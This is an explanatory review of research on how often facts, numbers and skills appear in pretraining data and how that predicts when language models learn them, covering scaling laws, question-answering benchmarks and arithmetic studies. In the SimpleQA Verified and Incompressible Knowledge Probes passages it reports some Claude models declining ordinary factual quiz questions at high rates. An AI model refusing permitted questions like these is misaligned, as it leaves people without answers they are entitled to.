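# Training-data frequency as a predictor of when language models acquire facts and skills

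## What it means to predict learning from counts

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train one on a large body of writing, the pretraining corpus, by repeatedly adjusting the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Some facts appear in the corpus millions of times and others only a handful of times, and models are generally more reliable on the common ones. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), a study of how models acquire named concepts, cites as the established result for facts that a model's knowledge of a fact correlates with how often it appeared in training.

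The pattern suggests that we could predict when a model will learn something from how often it occurs in the corpus. This seems fairly simple for a fact, such as the capital of a country. It is harder for a skill such as long division, a procedure that gives correct answers on new inputs, because it is not obvious what to count. The same question arises for models that learn from captioned images, where the items are visible things such as dog breeds or kitchen tools.

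### How a model learns and how researchers test it

Most current models are neural networks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes them as layers of connected nodes, with a training algorithm that changes the strengths of the connections when the network makes a mistake. During pretraining, the network processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Developers then refine it for particular uses during post-training. The report attributes much of the recent improvement in leading systems to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use. Counts in the pretraining corpus bear directly only on pretraining.

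Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the training algorithm compares this with the token that actually follows. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, write the quantity that training reduces, the loss, as an average over a passage of *T* predictions:

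loss = −(1/*T*) × the sum over positions of log *p*(next token | all the tokens before it)

With natural logarithms, a position contributes 0.69 to the sum if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 1/2, and 4.6 if it gave that token a probability of 1/100.

Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "Settlers founded the town of Orrin in 1642", about an invented town. The training algorithm treats this sentence as it does any other text, shifting the parameters so that "1642" becomes a little more probable after the preceding words. One such shift is small, and adjustments for other text may undo it, but a thousand can add up. This is the intuitive reason to expect that the number of times a fact appears affects how well the model learns it.

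To test whether a model has learned the date, a researcher asks for it without supplying any documents, so the model has to answer from its parameters. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) named this test "closed-book question answering." In *NanoKnow* (2026), which tested a family of small models on two standard sets of questions, closed-book accuracy rose with model size, and every model's accuracy jumped when the model also received a passage from its own training data that contained the answer. A model may well be able to find an answer in a passage without having it in its parameters, so the answers of a chatbot that searches the web before replying are poor evidence of what it learned in training.

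### Smooth averages and abrupt abilities

Average loss falls very regularly with scale, which can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the amount of computation. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that loss follows a power law in each of these quantities, meaning that multiplying the quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by another fixed factor. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary and positions. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95 when neither data nor computation was the bottleneck, and doubling the data multiplied it by about 0.94 when data was the bottleneck.

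Those figures are now out of date, and they come from one collection of web text. The general shape has held up better than the particular numbers. Cagnetta and colleagues derive the exponent for data from two measurable properties of the language: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how much the uncertainty about the next token shrinks as the model gets more context. The derived exponents matched the measured ones for small models they trained on synthetic short stories and on Wikipedia articles.

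However, the average loss doesn't show which predictions improved. A 5% lower loss could come from slightly better guesses everywhere, or from learning the date of Orrin and ten thousand other facts that the model previously got wrong. Single abilities often improve much less smoothly than the average. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats a definition from earlier work, which calls an ability "emergent" if models perform at random up to a certain scale and well above random beyond it.

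Researchers disagree about how much of this abruptness is real. The same survey reports the objection that a jump can result from the choice of score. If a five-token answer counts as correct only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right with probability 0.5 produces the full answer about 3% of the time. At a probability of 0.9 per token, it does so about 59% of the time. Steady improvement on individual tokens would therefore look as if the model had suddenly gained the ability.

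This cannot account for every case, because some jumps appear in the probabilities themselves. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starting points for each size. When the models had to continue a repeated string, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) and the next. The timing varied a good deal between starting points, and some of the smaller models never made the jump. Larger models made it earlier on average. If thousands of abilities each arrive suddenly but at different times, the average loss can still fall smoothly. The theory in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023)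 starts from this idea.

### Counts, shares and exposures

The count of an item is the number of times it occurs in the corpus. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts country names in the corpus of OLMo-2, a family of models whose developers published the training text. China occurs 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million. Even these counts take some care, because different names for the same country, such as "U.S.A." and "the United States", have to be counted together.

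An item's share is its count divided by the size of the corpus. Anyone comparing two corpora needs the share, because the same 6.8 million mentions would be a tenth as prominent in a corpus ten times as large.

An exposure is one occasion when the model trains on text that states the fact or exercises the skill. The number of exposures can differ from the count in the corpus. If developers train on the corpus twice, exposures double but the count stays the same. Halfway through a single pass, the model has had only about half of the exposures, so Chan and colleagues recomputed their counts up to each checkpoint.

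A more serious problem is that text can mention a thing without stating the fact in question. Most sentences that contain the word "Luxembourg" do not give the country's area. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) suggests that counting such mentions may be why studies of natural text report much slower learning than experiments that plant invented facts a known number of times. A co-occurrence count, the number of documents or text windows in which "Luxembourg" and the figure for its area both appear, is closer to the number of exposures, though both terms can appear in a document without any sentence that connects them.

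For skills and concepts, a count can differ widely from the amount of relevant training text. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* measured exposure to a concept by the frequency of the words in its name, which it describes as a coarse proxy. "Active voice" scores near the top of that scale because "active" and "voice" are ordinary words, but their frequency is a poor measure of how much text exercises the concept. The models acquired the concept later than its score would predict.

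### Zipf's law

Frequencies in language are extremely uneven, in a regular way. If one ranks words from the most to the least common, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one divided by its rank. The linguist George Kingsley Zipf described this in the 1930s and it carries his name, although *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) traces the observation to a publication by Estoup in 1916. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, give the general form:

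frequency ∝ 1 / rank^α

with α often close to 1 for natural language. The pattern extends beyond words. Chan and colleagues found a similar long-tailed distribution for the names of 215 countries and territories, and Neumann and Gros found the law in the positions that arise when a program plays board games against itself.

The following table shows what the law implies for an invented corpus of 100 billion tokens that mentions 10,000 towns, with α equal to 1.

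| Rank of town | Count | Share (mentions per billion tokens) | Text that contains 100 mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10 million tokens |
| 10 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 million tokens |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 billion tokens |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 billion tokens |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 100 billion tokens |

The hundred best-known towns get just over half of all the mentions. The nine thousand least-known towns, nine-tenths of the list, form the long tail and share less than a quarter of the mentions.

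The last column shows why forecasting from counts is attractive. If a model needed 100 mentions to learn where a town is, each tenfold increase in data would let it learn the locations of roughly ten times as many towns, and the table would give the order in which it learned them.

### Three meanings of "when"

"When does the model learn it?" can mean at what point in one training run, with how much data, or at what model size. An example with two invented facts shows how much the answers can differ.

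In a hypothetical training run on the same corpus of 100 billion tokens, the founding date of Orrin occurs in 1,000 documents, but they are all spaced evenly through the last tenth of the run. The name of Orrin's river occurs in 200 documents spread evenly through the whole run. In this example, a model with 160 million parameters needs 100 exposures to learn either fact, and a model with 70 million parameters learns neither from this corpus.

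| | Founding date | River |
|---|---|---|
| Point in the one run at which the 160-million model learns it | 91 billion tokens | 50 billion tokens |
| Size of a random sample of the corpus that suffices to teach it | 10 billion tokens | 50 billion tokens |
| Smaller of the two models that learns it from the full corpus | 160 million parameters | 160 million parameters |

The river comes first in the run. The date needs less data. On model size they tie.

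Shuffling the documents would bring the run into line with the data in this example, but in practice a checkpoint partway through a run still differs from a model whose full run used the same amount of data. Developers usually reduce the learning rate (the size of each parameter adjustment) as a run nears its end, and a checkpoint from the middle misses the benefit. *EvoLM* (2025) compared models that had completed a run of 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at 40 billion tokens from a run of 160 billion. Their scores on general benchmarks were nearly the same, at 49.4% and 49.1% respectively. After identical further training on example answers, the completed model solved 18.0% of the easiest problems in a mathematics test within sixteen attempts, compared with 9.4% for the checkpoint.

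One way around this is to train a separate model for each length of run. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) did this with four models at each size, matching each model's learning-rate schedule to the length of its run. Another way is to keep the learning rate constant in the main run and lower it only in a branch split off whenever a finished model is wanted, as *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) did.

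Data and model size also need to be considered separately, because more data may not make up for a smaller model. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) distinguish the part of a large model's advantage that a small model can gain by training for longer from the part it could not gain even with unlimited data. They argue from the form of the scaling laws that the second part exists.

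All three meanings depend on what counts as having learned something. For a forecast, acquisition is the point at which performance passes a stated threshold and stays there. Without the second condition, a researcher who stopped at a temporary peak would record an acquisition. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), a model with a billion parameters trained on a set of new documents for 100 passes. Its recall of the facts in them peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, while its average loss on the text went down and stayed down.

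### From a correlation to a forecast

The claim that frequency predicts learning may mean different things. The weakest version is that models answer questions about frequent items more accurately. Checking this requires only one fully trained model and a set of questions sorted by how often each item appears in the training data.

The claim that models learn frequent items earlier is stronger than the claim that a finished model knows frequent items better than rare ones, and does not follow from it. A finished model might answer 90% of questions about famous towns correctly and 40% of those about obscure ones, even though it began to improve on both at the same time. Because the stronger claim concerns order, testing it requires a series of checkpoints or a series of models.

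A still stronger claim is that frequency predicts the scale at which a model will learn an item. This requires forecasts such as "a model with a billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens, will have learned this, and one with half as many parameters will not". Knowing the exact order in which models learn items is not enough to make such a forecast.

Applied to skills, the strongest claim rests on an argument with four premises:

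1. A researcher can identify the item and count how often it occurs in the corpus.
2. Frequency causes learning and does not merely accompany it.
3. The frequency that a model needs falls predictably as scale grows.
4. Skills obey the same rule as facts.
5. Therefore, a researcher can forecast the scale at which a skill will arrive.

Counting an item in the training data requires finding every form in which it occurs. Huang and colleagues note that one natural task can take many surface forms, such as addition in equations, on receipts and in stories about apples. They avoided this problem by planting artificial tasks in the corpus at frequencies they chose.

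The clearest example of the difference between causing and accompanying comes from Chan and colleagues, who asked models which of two countries is larger. Early in training, the models tended to pick the name that had occurred more often. They would therefore favour France, with 211.5 million mentions, over Brazil, which has 67.3 million mentions but about fifteen times the area. Larger countries do tend to get more mentions, so a model with this habit gives many correct answers even if it has learned nothing about areas.

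The premise about scale is that the threshold frequency, the lowest share of the training data at which a model of a given size learns an item, falls along a regular curve as models get larger. If so, researchers can measure the threshold on small models and extend the curve to larger ones. Without this premise, they could still rank skills by frequency, but could not predict how large a model must be to learn each one.

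The premise about skills extends the rule from stored answers to procedures that must work on inputs absent from the training data. Michaud and colleagues build this premise into their theory by using a single kind of unit, the quantum, for both pieces of knowledge and skills. Without it, the other premises would support forecasts only about facts.

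## Facts: answers to questions and the number of relevant documents

To test whether models answer more accurately about frequent facts, researchers need to count the relevant training documents for each question, which is hard in an enormous corpus. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) developed a way to do this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, first released in 2022.

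### Counting documents that mention both things

The method starts with entity linking. A program finds each mention of a person, place or thing in a text and links it to an entry in a reference database, so that "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" share one entry. Kandpal and colleagues ran such a program over 2.1 terabytes of text from five corpora, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. For every entity, they stored a list of the documents that mention it.

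They then ran the program on quiz questions. If the question is where the poet Dante was born, the program finds Dante in the question and Florence among the accepted answers. The documents in which the program found both entities are the "relevant documents" for that question, and the number of these documents is the question's co-occurrence count. When a question named several entities, the researchers used the one that shared the most documents with the answer. When they found no shared document, they assumed that the program had made a mistake and dropped the question. Their results therefore don't cover facts whose two entities never appear in the same document.

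To check how often relevant documents state the fact, the researchers drew 300 questions from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and read one relevant document for each. Of these documents, 33% had enough information to answer the question, another 27% had some relevant information, and the remaining 40% were no help.

A question with 100 relevant documents may therefore have had only about 33 exposures in the strict sense. If the error is similar for rare and common facts, every count is about three times too large, which shifts a curve on a logarithmic scale sideways without changing its slope. The general pattern would then be little affected, but estimates of how many exposures a fact needs would be too high.

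### About ten points for each factor of ten

Kandpal and colleagues tested two families of open models, GPT-Neo (125 million to 20 billion parameters) and BLOOM (560 million to 176 billion), after linking the entities in the models' training text. Each model saw four example questions with answers, then answered a new question using only its parameters.

On TriviaQA, the accuracy of the largest BLOOM model rose from 25% to above 55% as the number of relevant documents went from 10 to 10,000. That is a gain of about 30 points over three factors of ten, so each factor of ten is worth about 10 points and each doubling about 3:

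accuracy ≈ 25% + 10 points × log₁₀(relevant documents / 10)

This is a log-linear relation, in which accuracy rises by a fixed amount each time frequency is multiplied by a fixed factor. Equal gains in accuracy therefore require more and more documents. Going from 10 documents to 100 takes 90 more, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 takes 9,000 more. The formula only joins the two reported endpoints, and it can't hold at every frequency because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

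The trend was similar for GPT-Neo, and for both model families on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. Larger models were also much more accurate, even on very common facts. On TriviaQA questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest.

Later work has found the same relation in a newer model. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) examined an OLMo model after about 1.7 trillion tokens of training. Across languages, the logarithm of a fact's frequency had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled the fact correctly.

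In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) hand-checked 700 sentences that models had written in answer to questions. Of the sentences whose subject and object never occurred together in the reference corpus, a copy of Wikipedia, 24% were correct, compared with 81% of those whose subject and object occurred together at least 20 times. This is weaker evidence about learning than it looks, because a false sentence tends to join two things that don't belong together, and such pairs will be rare in Wikipedia whatever the model has learned.

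### Whether frequency is really the cause

Kandpal and colleagues used human answers to Natural Questions to test whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. Five people had answered each question with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so the researchers could score one person against the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models did worst. The researchers suggest that this is because questions about obscure subjects tend to be simple and the articles people had to read are shorter.

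So the rare questions aren't harder to understand. But the people could read the relevant text while the models had to answer from memory, so the comparison doesn't show that rare facts are as easy to memorise as common ones. An obscure person may have an unusual name, or a birthplace with no other clues to it in the corpus, and either could make the fact harder to learn from the same number of exposures.

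The number of documents that mention the question's entity also correlates with accuracy, as does the number that mention the answer's entity. But neither count predicted accuracy among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents. Seeing a lot about Dante doesn't seem to help a model with a fact about him that the corpus hardly ever states. The two counts probably work for other questions because famous things appear alongside many other things.

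The most serious worry is that some unknown factor makes certain facts both common and easy to learn. To test this, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a corpus of web pages. They sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency band (1 to 10 relevant documents, 10 to 100, and so on), deleted all their relevant documents from the corpus, and trained a second model on what was left. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, and the two did about equally badly on questions that had few.

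This is good evidence that documents containing both entities cause correct answers. If the common questions had been easy for some other reason, deleting the documents should have made little difference. But the experiment was imprecise, because the deletions removed about 30% of the corpus. Documents that mention both Dante and Florence also contain a lot about Italy and medieval poetry, and the second model missed that material too. It also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall.

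The researchers tried to allow for the general decline by looking only at questions whose documents they had deleted. I don't think this separates the effect of the deletion from the general decline. To do that, they would want to compare these questions with equally common ones whose documents were left in place. Still, a slight general decline could hardly explain a large drop concentrated on the common facts.

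The experiment also compared all of a fact's documents with none of them. It didn't test any number in between, so it can't show how much a hundred documents add to the first ten.

### Using someone else's corpus

Most developers don't publish their training text, so outsiders can't count the relevant documents in it. Kandpal and colleagues compared five corpora and found that counts from one can partly substitute for counts from another. For each pair of corpora, they ranked the TriviaQA questions by number of relevant documents and measured how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means an identical order. The correlations ranged from 0.87, for Wikipedia against either the Pile (GPT-Neo's training corpus) or ROOTS (BLOOM's), to 0.97, for ROOTS against either the Pile or C4.

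Researchers can use counts from an open corpus to estimate roughly how facts rank by frequency in a closed model's training data. Kandpal and colleagues did this for GPT-3 by scaling up counts from an open collection of web pages, though they put the results in an appendix because of the uncertainties. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) explored the same approach for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, using entity counts from Dolma, the corpus behind the OLMo models.

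The five corpora agree only on how facts rank by number of relevant documents, and forecasting when a model will learn a fact also requires knowing that fact's share of the training data. The corpora predate 2023 and are mostly English, so the agreement may be weaker for the undisclosed mixtures that developers use now.

### PopQA and the popularity of the subject

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) measured a subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page, without using a corpus. This takes much less work than entity linking and requires only the question, while a co-occurrence count also requires the answer.

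The question set PopQA was built because existing sets mostly concern well-known subjects. It contains about 14,000 questions, made by sampling facts of 16 types, such as a film's director or a person's occupation, from the database Wikidata and putting them into fixed templates. GPT-3, the strongest of the ten models tested, answered 35% correctly. Larger models did better than smaller ones, but nearly all of the improvement was on questions about popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16%, and GPT-3 scored 19%.

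Even those low scores probably overstate what the models had memorised. Accuracy on questions about a subject's country was high and hardly varied with the subject's popularity, and the researchers suggest that models often guess the country from clues such as the subject's name. Accuracy rose clearly with popularity on questions about who directed a work, where the answer is harder to guess.

Kandpal and colleagues found more benefit from larger models. On questions from Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of its parameter count, although extrapolating this trend suggests that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy. Mallen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the question sets, because earlier ones contain few very obscure subjects. This seems plausible, since a fact that is rare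 in Natural Questions could be fairly ordinary in PopQA.

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) later compared popularity with exact counts. They annotated the whole of English Wikipedia, including indirect mentions such as "the team", and trained twelve models of up to a billion parameters on it. The number of passages containing both subject and answer predicted PopQA accuracy better than page views or counts of either entity alone did. As in the PopQA study, larger models did better mainly on frequent facts. Size made little difference to accuracy on facts that appeared in fewer than 100 passages, though all the models were small.

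The wording of the passages may matter too. Among facts that appeared in more than 1,000 passages, Gottesman and colleagues found that the ones their largest model got right had a higher proportion of passages that named both entities explicitly. A model may learn less from a passage that says "he" or "the 47th president" than from one that gives the name. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore counts all mentions of each question's subject and, separately, mentions under the name that the question uses.

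### How recent models do on rare facts

Small models still do badly. In the tests by Fan and colleagues, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters answered 32% of PopQA correctly before any further training, and Qwen3 with 8 billion answered 21%. On SimpleQA, a harder set of mostly obscure questions that OpenAI released in 2024, they scored 6% and 3%.

The largest models have improved much more. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, reduced to 1,000 questions, such as how many games a particular college basketball player appeared in during one season. Models have to answer without searching. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 55.6, which combines the proportion of all questions answered correctly with the proportion correct among those attempted. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, reports 74% for Gemini 3.1 Pro,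 which Google released in February 2026, and 94% for the best model it tracks.

Some differences between models have little to do with knowledge. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page reports that, when given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% of the time, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In August 2026 Epoch AI began adding an instruction not to decline and withdrew its earlier scores. It also suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct was trained on the test questions.

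These scores also depend on how strongly the questions were selected for difficulty, so they shouldn't be read as the percentage of rare facts that a model knows. Haas and colleagues preferentially kept questions that leading models got wrong. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) similarly selected its 2,104 questions to be difficult for a group of open models and to have answers that appear in Wikipedia. Sets like these are still useful for comparing models.

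*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models without tools on seven tiers of increasingly obscure questions. Half of the questions in the last tier concern computer scientists whose work has few citations, and the rest concern things like the founding years of little-known institutions. The best models got only about 22–28% of this tier right, and Li thinks some of those answers were lucky guesses.

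The low score is partly due to the test's design, since the last tier consists of questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro had failed. Li's comparison across model sizes is more informative. Among 93 open models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 points to the average over all tiers, and newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Refusals also affect this test. Claude Opus 4.8 scored below Opus 4.5, which Li attributes mostly to Opus 4.8 declining more readily.

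High scores on single questions can also overstate what a model knows. *Beyond Questions* (2026) scored models on how accurate their output was and how much of the expected material it covered. GPT-5.4 had the highest combined score, at only 0.378 out of 1, and no model did well on both measures.

### Missing facts and facts that models fail to recall

A model may answer a question wrongly because the fact is absent from its parameters, or because the question didn't bring out a fact that is there. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these cases apart in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models.

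To test storage, the researchers gave a model the original article up to the point where the answer appears, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about it. If most of its attempts at either task were right, they counted the fact as stored. To test recall, they asked four questions without the article. Two followed the order of the text (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two reversed it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?). They counted the fact as recalled only if the model was right most of the time on all four.

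By this standard, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them directly. Allowing the models to "think", which means generating intermediate text before the answer, reduced the failures to 11–12%. The results for Gemini 3 Pro show where popularity made a difference:

| Gemini 3 Pro | Least-viewed fifth of pages | Most-viewed fifth of pages |
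|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled directly | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Stored facts recalled with thinking | 83.4% | 95.9% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of facts that the model had stored and could directly recall, which was about 60% for rare facts and 84% for popular ones. If the model had stored the rare facts as often as the popular ones, the 60% would have risen only to 63%, so nearly all of the gap comes from recall.

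The test makes recall look worse than storage, because a fact counts as stored if the model succeeds at one of two tasks, with a long passage to help it, but as known only if it succeeds on all four questions. Since the same rules apply to rare and popular facts, the difference between the two columns is more reliable than the absolute levels. Calderon and colleagues also point out that Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts and that developers are likely to prioritise it in training.

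Storage is still the main problem for small models. Gemma 3 had failed to store 85% of facts with one billion parameters, but only 23% with 27 billion. Even the largest models have presumably failed to store many facts. In Li's tests, thinking helped most with moderately obscure questions and made no difference in the last tier. If models had stored the facts in that tier and merely failed to recall them, thinking would probably have recovered at least a few.

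Further training gives some independent support for the recall explanation. Fan and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers and for sentences whose subject and object often occur together in Wikipedia. The training questions came from different datasets than the test questions, and the models had no access to Wikipedia when answering. The accuracy of Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters still rose by 13 points on PopQA, which suggests that it already contained many of the answers, though some of the gain could come from learning the expected format. On SimpleQA it rose by only 4 points, perhaps because the model contained fewer of those answers.

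This complicates any forecast of when a model will acquire a fact. A test that has the model complete the original passage will detect the fact at a lower training-data frequency than a question asked out of context. For the largest models, a correlation between frequency and correct answers may mostly reflect how easily they recall stored facts.

### What retrieval changes

Giving a model the relevant text removes most of the disadvantage of rare facts. When Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, accuracy rose sharply, especially for rare facts. The usual trend reversed, and the models did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, as people had. When an ordinary keyword search supplied the text instead, the models still improved at every frequency, although the search was slightly less successful for rare facts.

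Search can also make answers worse. Mallen and colleagues gave GPT-3 the top search result for each PopQA question, which corrected 17% of all answers but turned another 10% from right to wrong. The retrieved passage contained the answer in 88% of the cases where it helped and only 14% of the cases where it hurt. They got better results by using search only when the subject's popularity fell below a threshold. The best version reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points above any method that treated all questions alike.

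## Arithmetic: accuracy and the frequency of the numbers

*Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) found that open models from 2021 multiplied far more accurately when the numbers were common in their training data. A model that had learned to multiply should do about as well with uncommon numbers, because it could work out the product of 23 and 18 without having read it, whereas it would have to have read a poet's birthplace.

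### The performance gap

The experiments used GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and two GPT-Neo models with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion, all trained on the Pile. The questions had the form "What is 24 times 18?", with a first number below 100 and a second between 1 and 50, which gives 5,000 questions each for multiplication and addition. Each prompt contained up to 16 solved examples.

For every question, Razeghi and colleagues counted how often the first number occurs in the Pile, how often the two numbers occur within five words of each other, and how often the first number occurs within five words of the correct answer. They then defined the performance gap:

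performance gap = accuracy on the most frequent tenth of terms − accuracy on the least frequent tenth

For single numbers, this compares the ten most common first numbers with the ten least common. GPT-J had the following results with two solved examples in the prompt:

| | Overall accuracy | Gap by first number | Gap by pair of numbers | Gap by first number and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9% | 77.6 points | 79.3 points | 89.9 points |
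| Addition | 88.2% | 16.8 points | 21.7 points | 21.9 points |

A gap of 77.6 points means the model got at least 77.6% of the multiplications right for the ten most common numbers, and at most 22.4% for the ten least common. Accuracy could differ a lot even between neighbouring numbers. GPT-J was over 20 points more accurate when multiplying 24 than 23, which is less common in the Pile. Even the rarer numbers in the test occur millions of times.

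Adding more solved examples to the prompt hardly helped. With 16 examples, multiplication accuracy was 40.9% and the gap was 73.3 points, so the model's errors did not come from misunderstanding the question. The smaller models were less accurate, and their correct answers were also concentrated on common numbers.

In a harder version, the researchers replaced "times" and "plus" with the symbol "#", so the model had to infer the operation from the examples. When the number of examples increased from 2 to 16, accuracy on multiplication rose from 3.1% to 11.0%. The gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers also grew, from 14.1 to 39.6 percentage points, so most of the improvement was evidently on common numbers.

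The researchers also asked GPT-J to convert units of time, which should be easier because the multiplier stays the same. The gaps were still large for most units. With 16 examples, the model converted minutes to seconds correctly 58.4% of the time, with a gap of 82.7 points between numbers that often occur near the word "minutes" and numbers that rarely do. Converting decades to years was the exception:

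| Solved examples in the prompt | Accuracy, decades to years | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 14.3 points |
| 2 | 76.5% | 38.8 points |
| 4 | 96.7% | 2.9 points |
| 8 | 99.6% | 0 points |

Razeghi and colleagues suggest that the model could generalise because the task only requires adding a zero to the end of the number, but they acknowledge that they may have counted the wrong thing.

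The gap of zero in the last row is weak evidence, because a model that makes almost no mistakes can't have a large gap. The result with four examples is more informative, because the gap was only 2.9 points when it could have been about 30 if all the remaining mistakes had fallen on the rarest numbers. A model of this kind seems able to apply a rule about equally well to common and rare numbers, at least when the rule is very simple.

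### Frequent numbers are often easier numbers

Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that has learned to reason shouldn't do much worse on rare terms, and that its developers shouldn't claim it can reason until they have shown this. However, they make no causal claim and acknowledge that there may be confounders.

Difficulty is a confounder. According to *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), small integers, round numbers and common dates dominate the numbers in pretraining text. The ten most common numbers below 100 therefore probably include 1, 2 and 10, which are the easiest to multiply by.

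Suppose a model multiplies digit by digit and gets each step right 90% of the time. The problem 3 × 7 takes one step, so the model will answer it correctly 90% of the time. A problem like 47 × 38 takes four single-digit multiplications and perhaps three additions, so the model will get it right about 48% of the time (0.9⁷). The gap between the two problems is 42 points, although the frequency of the numbers plays no part in how the model works.

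The two rows for GPT-J also show that the frequency of the numbers can't be the whole explanation. The addition and multiplication questions use the same numbers, with the same counts, but accuracy was 88.2% on addition and 35.9% on multiplication. Either multiplication is harder for the model to carry out, or the corpus contains many more of the relevant sums than products.

The comparison of 24 with 23 is better in this respect, because the numbers are almost the same size and neither is round. But 24 has more factors, so more of its multiples are also products of other small numbers. The comparison also uses only one pair, chosen as an illustration.

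Tokenisation is another possible confounder, since one number may be a single token while another is split into several. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) lists tokenisation and corpus frequency as effects that any comparison of numerical answers must control for.

### Stored answers or an unreliable procedure

On one reading of the gap, the model has memorised that 24 × 18 is 432, much as it memorises a capital city. On another, it follows a general procedure and makes mistakes. These readings make different predictions:

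| Test | Stored answers | Unreliable procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Compare common and rare problems of equal difficulty | The gap remains | The gap shrinks or disappears |
| Compare short and long problems that are equally common | Accuracy is similar | Accuracy is lower on long problems |
| Remove one problem from the training text | The model fails on that problem | Accuracy hardly changes |
| Examine the wrong answers | Many are answers to other familiar problems | Many contain a slip in one digit or a carry |

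The gap by first number and answer is the closest of the three to a test of whether products are memorised, and it is also the largest, at 89.9 points. It only weakly supports memorisation, though, because small numbers tend to have small products, which are also common and easy to reach.

The accuracy of a general procedure could also depend on frequency if the model represents rare numbers less precisely. A model first turns each token into a list of values called an embedding. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, recovered numbers from the embeddings of several open models almost perfectly, and found that the remaining imprecision explains a large part of the models' errors in elementary arithmetic. If that imprecision is worse for rare numbers, which is a conjecture, then frequency would affect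 accuracy even in a model that had stored no answers. The first row of the table would then no longer distinguish the two readings, and researchers would have to rely on the other rows.

A task whose most common case is also its hardest helps separate frequency from difficulty. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, used shift ciphers, which replace every letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 3 is easy to decode by counting back three letters, and a shift of 25 by counting forward one. A shift of 13 takes the most counting, because the answer is 13 letters away in either direction, but it is by far the most common shift on the internet, where people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions.

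The researchers had GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 decode seven-letter words one letter at a time. Accuracy generally fell as the number of counting steps increased, which is consistent with an unreliable procedure, but it jumped at a shift of 13, probably because the models had memorised that shift. In a statistical analysis of GPT-4's answers, the frequency of the shift and the number of steps each had a clear effect when the other was held constant.

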